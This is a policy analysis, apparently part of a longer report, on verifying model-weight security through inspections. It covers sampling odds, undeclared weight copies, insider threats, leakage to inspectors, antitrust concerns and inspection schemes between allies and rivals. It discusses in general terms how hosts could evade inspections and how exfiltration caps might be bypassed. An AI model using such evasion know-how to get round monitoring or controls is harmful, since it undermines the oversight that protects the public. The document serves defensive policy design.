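A sample can tell inspectors a good deal about a careless host and rather little about one with a few faults. Suppose that three of the 262 controls at a site fail and that inspectors recognise every failure they test. The sample leaves 232 controls untested. The chance that all three failures are among them is

*(232 ÷ 262) × (231 ÷ 261) × (230 ÷ 260) = 0.69*

So the chance of finding at least one failure is about 31 per cent. If 20 controls fail, the same calculation multiplies 20 fractions, ending with 213 ÷ 243, and the chance of missing them all falls to about 8 per cent.

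| Controls that fail, out of 262 | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 24 | 95% |

The last row shows that if a site passes all 30 tests, the inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 24 of its controls fail, but they can't rule out ten failures. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one of three failing controls, they would need to test 140, more than half the list.

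The sample is more useful against a host that knowingly signs a false statement. A 31 per cent chance of being caught at each visit is a serious risk if the penalty is large. If three failures persist and the inspectors draw a new sample from the full list at each visit, they have about a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one of the failures within four visits. The inspectors should keep controls they have already tested in the draw, or the host will know that it can neglect them.

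Some controls are too important to leave to random sampling. Inspectors could always test the ten most important and draw 20 of the other 252 at random. If three of those 252 fail, the chance of finding at least one is 22 per cent, down from 31 per cent if all 30 were drawn at random from the full list. But the team would always check the approval rule, the limit on outgoing data and the rest of the top ten. That is probably a good trade, since one missing control of that kind can undo the protection that many others provide.

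The 92 per cent figure assumes that inspectors recognise every failure they test. That is optimistic, because many faults are easy to miss in a day, as the technicians at Y-12 showed. If inspectors notice only half of the failures they test, the chance of finding at least one of 20 falls to about 70 per cent.

### Undeclared copies and dishonest insiders

These percentages describe only controls at declared sites, and no sample can include a copy of the weights that the developer did not declare. All 262 controls could work at the three sites while an undeclared old checkpoint remained on a fourth company's server.

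Such a copy need not involve deceit. An engineer may have made it to debug a failed training run and forgotten it. Nuclear inspectors had similar trouble with secret facilities. Baker found that an early IAEA system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect them, and that Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. The IAEA later gained wider access and began to use tips from national intelligence agencies. A hidden copy of the weights would be harder to find than a hidden enrichment plant, because it needs only a disk, while the plant needs buildings, power and equipment that someone may notice.

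Inspectors can still look for traces of undeclared copies by comparing the declared ones with storage purchase records, backup schedules and logs of large transfers. They can also ask junior staff where they would look for last year's version of the model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by people who build verification tools, mentions another technique, proof of secure erasure. The inspectors send a machine enough random data to fill its memory, then ask for the data back. If the machine returns all of it, there was no room left for a hidden copy. This works only on machines the inspectors know about, and it interrupts the machine's work.

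The calculation also leaves out insiders, but for a different reason. A control can work exactly as the standard requires and still let through a thief who is authorized to have access. If 24 people are allowed to handle the weights, the access list passes inspection whether or not one of them works for a foreign intelligence service. Two-person approval makes theft harder for a lone spy, but not for two spies working together or for one whose colleague approves every request.

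An inspection can reduce the danger from insiders by checking how many people have access, whether they still need it and whether anyone reviews what they do, but it can't establish whether those people are loyal. Sampling more controls would not help, because disloyalty isn't a fault in a control. Herman Simm's case suggests that investigators, colleagues who report odd behaviour and governments that share what they know about a job applicant have a better chance of finding a spy.

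### Whether inspectors learn how to steal what they inspect

A developer has good reason to fear inspectors, because some of what they learn about its defences, unlike the number of warheads on a missile, would remain useful to a thief for years. Giving outsiders access also creates new ways for attackers to get in. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. That does not necessarily mean the group could copy the model's weights.

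The risk that inspectors add matters more when the host is already secure. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. Inspections lead to repairs that cut this risk by a quarter, but the inspectors add a separate risk of 1 per cent. The total falls to about 8.4 per cent, so the inspections are worth having. For a better-guarded developer that starts at 2 per cent, the total would rise to about 2.5 per cent. The best-protected companies may therefore have a legitimate reason to resist inspection, and a scheme would help them only if its own risk were very low.

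Governments can use inspectors with security clearances, whose backgrounds they have investigated more fully than a company could. Thiergart and colleagues regard their five-tier vetting system as the best private substitute for a clearance, but leave open whether it is enough at SL5. Clearances deter some bad candidates but not all, since Simm held one, and a clearance from one government reassures another only if the two are on good terms. Vetting is therefore better combined with rules that limit what each inspector learns. For example, the person who tests the cameras doesn't need to know who approves copies.

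Under managed access, the host can conceal whatever the inspectors don't need to see. Brazil's settlement with the IAEA over the centrifuges at Resende shows that the two sides can negotiate what stays visible. For model weights, the first thing to hide is often the exact file size, because it can reveal how many parameters the model has, which a competitor would like to know. If each parameter is stored in two bytes, for example, a two-terabyte file holds about a trillion of them. The inspectors may only need to know that the file is too large to be copied out quickly through a capped connection. Managed access works less well for the defences themselves, because inspectors can't test alarm settings that the host has hidden.

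A neutral firm or agency with no model of its own has less use for the host's trade secrets than a rival developer would, so using one as the assessor deals well with commercial worries. It does little about espionage, since a foreign intelligence service could still recruit the assessor or steal the assessor's notes. The safest course is for the assessor to leave the notes in a locked room at the host's site and take away only the short report.

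Inspectors can sometimes use hardware to check compliance without learning anything else. A chip with a built-in secret key can sign a statement that it is running approved software, and an inspector in another country can check the signature. According to an article in Lawfare, people remember what they see, but programmers can write code that keeps only the agreed answer, and all sides can read that code beforehand. The article describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to one another.

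This is the most promising answer to the leakage problem, but it covers only part of the work. Thiergart and colleagues note that an important protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that the makers of commercial chips don't claim to stop physical attacks on the hardware. A government with the chip in its own building could carry out such an attack. *AI Security Priorities* also warns that today's protected areas inside processors may be too weak for highly sensitive national security settings, and calls for research into stronger hardware for weights. Hardware could probably confirm which software runs and whether memory is encrypted. Even with perfect chips, people would still have to check that guards stay at their posts, and test the doors, the disposal of old disks and the requirement for a second approver.

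### Competing companies

Developers are unlikely to accept a joint panel of one another's engineers. A visiting engineer from a competitor would see how the host arranges its chips, when it trains and which employees know most, and could use this knowledge without stealing anything. Even after promising confidentiality, the engineer would still remember any useful ideas back at work. The companies could accept a neutral assessor or a shared agency that tells the others only whether each member passed and whether it fixed any faults on time.

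Security staff at rival AI firms already cooperate on the standard itself. The contributors who agreed to be named in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Their contributions don't commit their employers, and the draft says that contributors need not agree with all of it. But their involvement suggests that security staff at rival firms can discuss physical and network security without much difficulty, perhaps because they all face the same thieves.

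Competition law strengthens the case for an outside body. The American Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. Members of an inspection scheme could break these laws if they used it to learn one another's plans for new models, agree to delay a release, or shut out a smaller rival. In 1988, the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to makers of steel pipe who had packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic pipe out of an influential building code.

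Companies can avoid most of the antitrust risk by limiting what they share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A security scheme is probably safest if any developer can join, small developers can afford the fees, and the results contain nothing about prices, customers or release dates. Lawyers would worry more about an agreement among members to refuse business to anyone who failed. A government could lawfully impose that penalty, which gives companies one reason to want officials involved.

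The assessor's independence would still need protection. Assigning assessors at random would help little while so few firms are qualified to assess. A shared agency with permanent staff would not have to compete for its members' business, but it would take longer to build and would depend on a few very large members for its budget.

### Allied states

Allies could accept a joint panel or a shared agency more easily than companies could, because allied governments already have agreements to protect each other's secrets and recognise each other's clearances. The United States and Britain could send a mixed team to a developer in California and then to a data centre in England that runs its models. Each government could then apply the lessons at home. A shared agency would suit a larger alliance, which would otherwise need hundreds of bilateral visits.

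Joint inspection is difficult mainly because private companies own most of what the inspectors would examine. A government can admit foreign officials to its own ministries, but it needs a law or a contract to let them into OpenAI's server rooms. Companies may also suspect that an allied official will pass commercial secrets to a national champion, such as Mistral in France. They have reason to ask even allied inspectors for the managed access that Pfizer wanted when Russian inspectors came in 1994.

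Allies also have unequal amounts to inspect. The United States has several leading developers, while many of its allies have none and mainly host data centres or buy services. Full reciprocity would therefore expose American companies far more than foreign ones. A fairer exchange might let each side inspect the sites whose security it depends on. An American team could check a data centre in Norway that stores American weights. Norwegian officials could check an American developer if Norway's government or hospitals relied on its model, because a thief who stole the weights could study them for weaknesses.

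Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies develop advanced AI through a public-private partnership. All the members would then have a stake in one set of weights, which would make joint inspection much easier to justify. Without such a partnership, certifying countries may be the practical place to begin. Each government would inspect its own developers to a common standard, a visiting team would observe a few of the inspections, and an owner of weights who didn't like the result could decline to store them in that country.

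### Rival states

The United States and China are in a much harder position, because each is among the attackers that the other most wants to stop. An American inspector at a Chinese laboratory would gather the information that an American intelligence agency needs to break in, and the same is true of a Chinese inspector at an American laboratory. Neither government could easily trust the other's inspectors to keep that information secret. The two governments also may not want each other's weights to be safe from their own spies.

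Rival governments share an interest in keeping weights away from terrorists and criminals. They would have a stronger reason to protect weights if they agreed to limit AI development, since a country that kept to the limits would be at a serious disadvantage if the other stole its best model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge joint work by whether it would spread dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create openings for harm. They conclude that research on verification methods may be suitable for cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of a model's hacking skills could also help someone train those skills. A country that tells a rival how to guard a server room runs less of that risk, but the rival may then close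 an entrance that the country's own spies were using.

Rivals could therefore accept self-attestation by states, which keeps foreign inspectors away from the defences. Each government would inspect its own developers and sign a statement about the results, and the two would exchange their standards and report major thefts. This would have all the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention's declarations, but both governments would at least appoint officials whose job was to discuss model-weight security.

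A stronger version could check what leaves a site without examining what is inside. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked any load large enough to contain a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. For an AI data centre, both countries could build a device that caps outgoing data, take it apart to look for hidden functions, and install it on every declared cable. Inspectors would need to see the cables and the device, but would learn little about the alarms, the staff or the model. Unlike missiles, however, model weights could be carried out on a pocket-sized drive or sent through an undeclared cable.

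Some of the parts for such a device exist, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers of their own plan could be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a sympathetic account of how verification between adversaries might work, also says that many pieces need extensive work. A third country might provide inspectors in the meantime, as neutral states have done for ceasefires, but it would have to persuade both governments that its staff could resist the two best-funded intelligence services in the world.

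The politics are less advanced than the technology. In September 2026 an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed five initial outcomes for talks between the United States and China, including an emergency line, a shared definition of a serious threat and a working group on testing. It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The two governments will not soon let each other into their most valuable data centres, but they might agree to test a jointly built device on a small cluster that holds nothing secret. If engineers from both sides spent a year trying to get a dummy file past it, they would learn how well the device worked before either country had to trust it with real weights.
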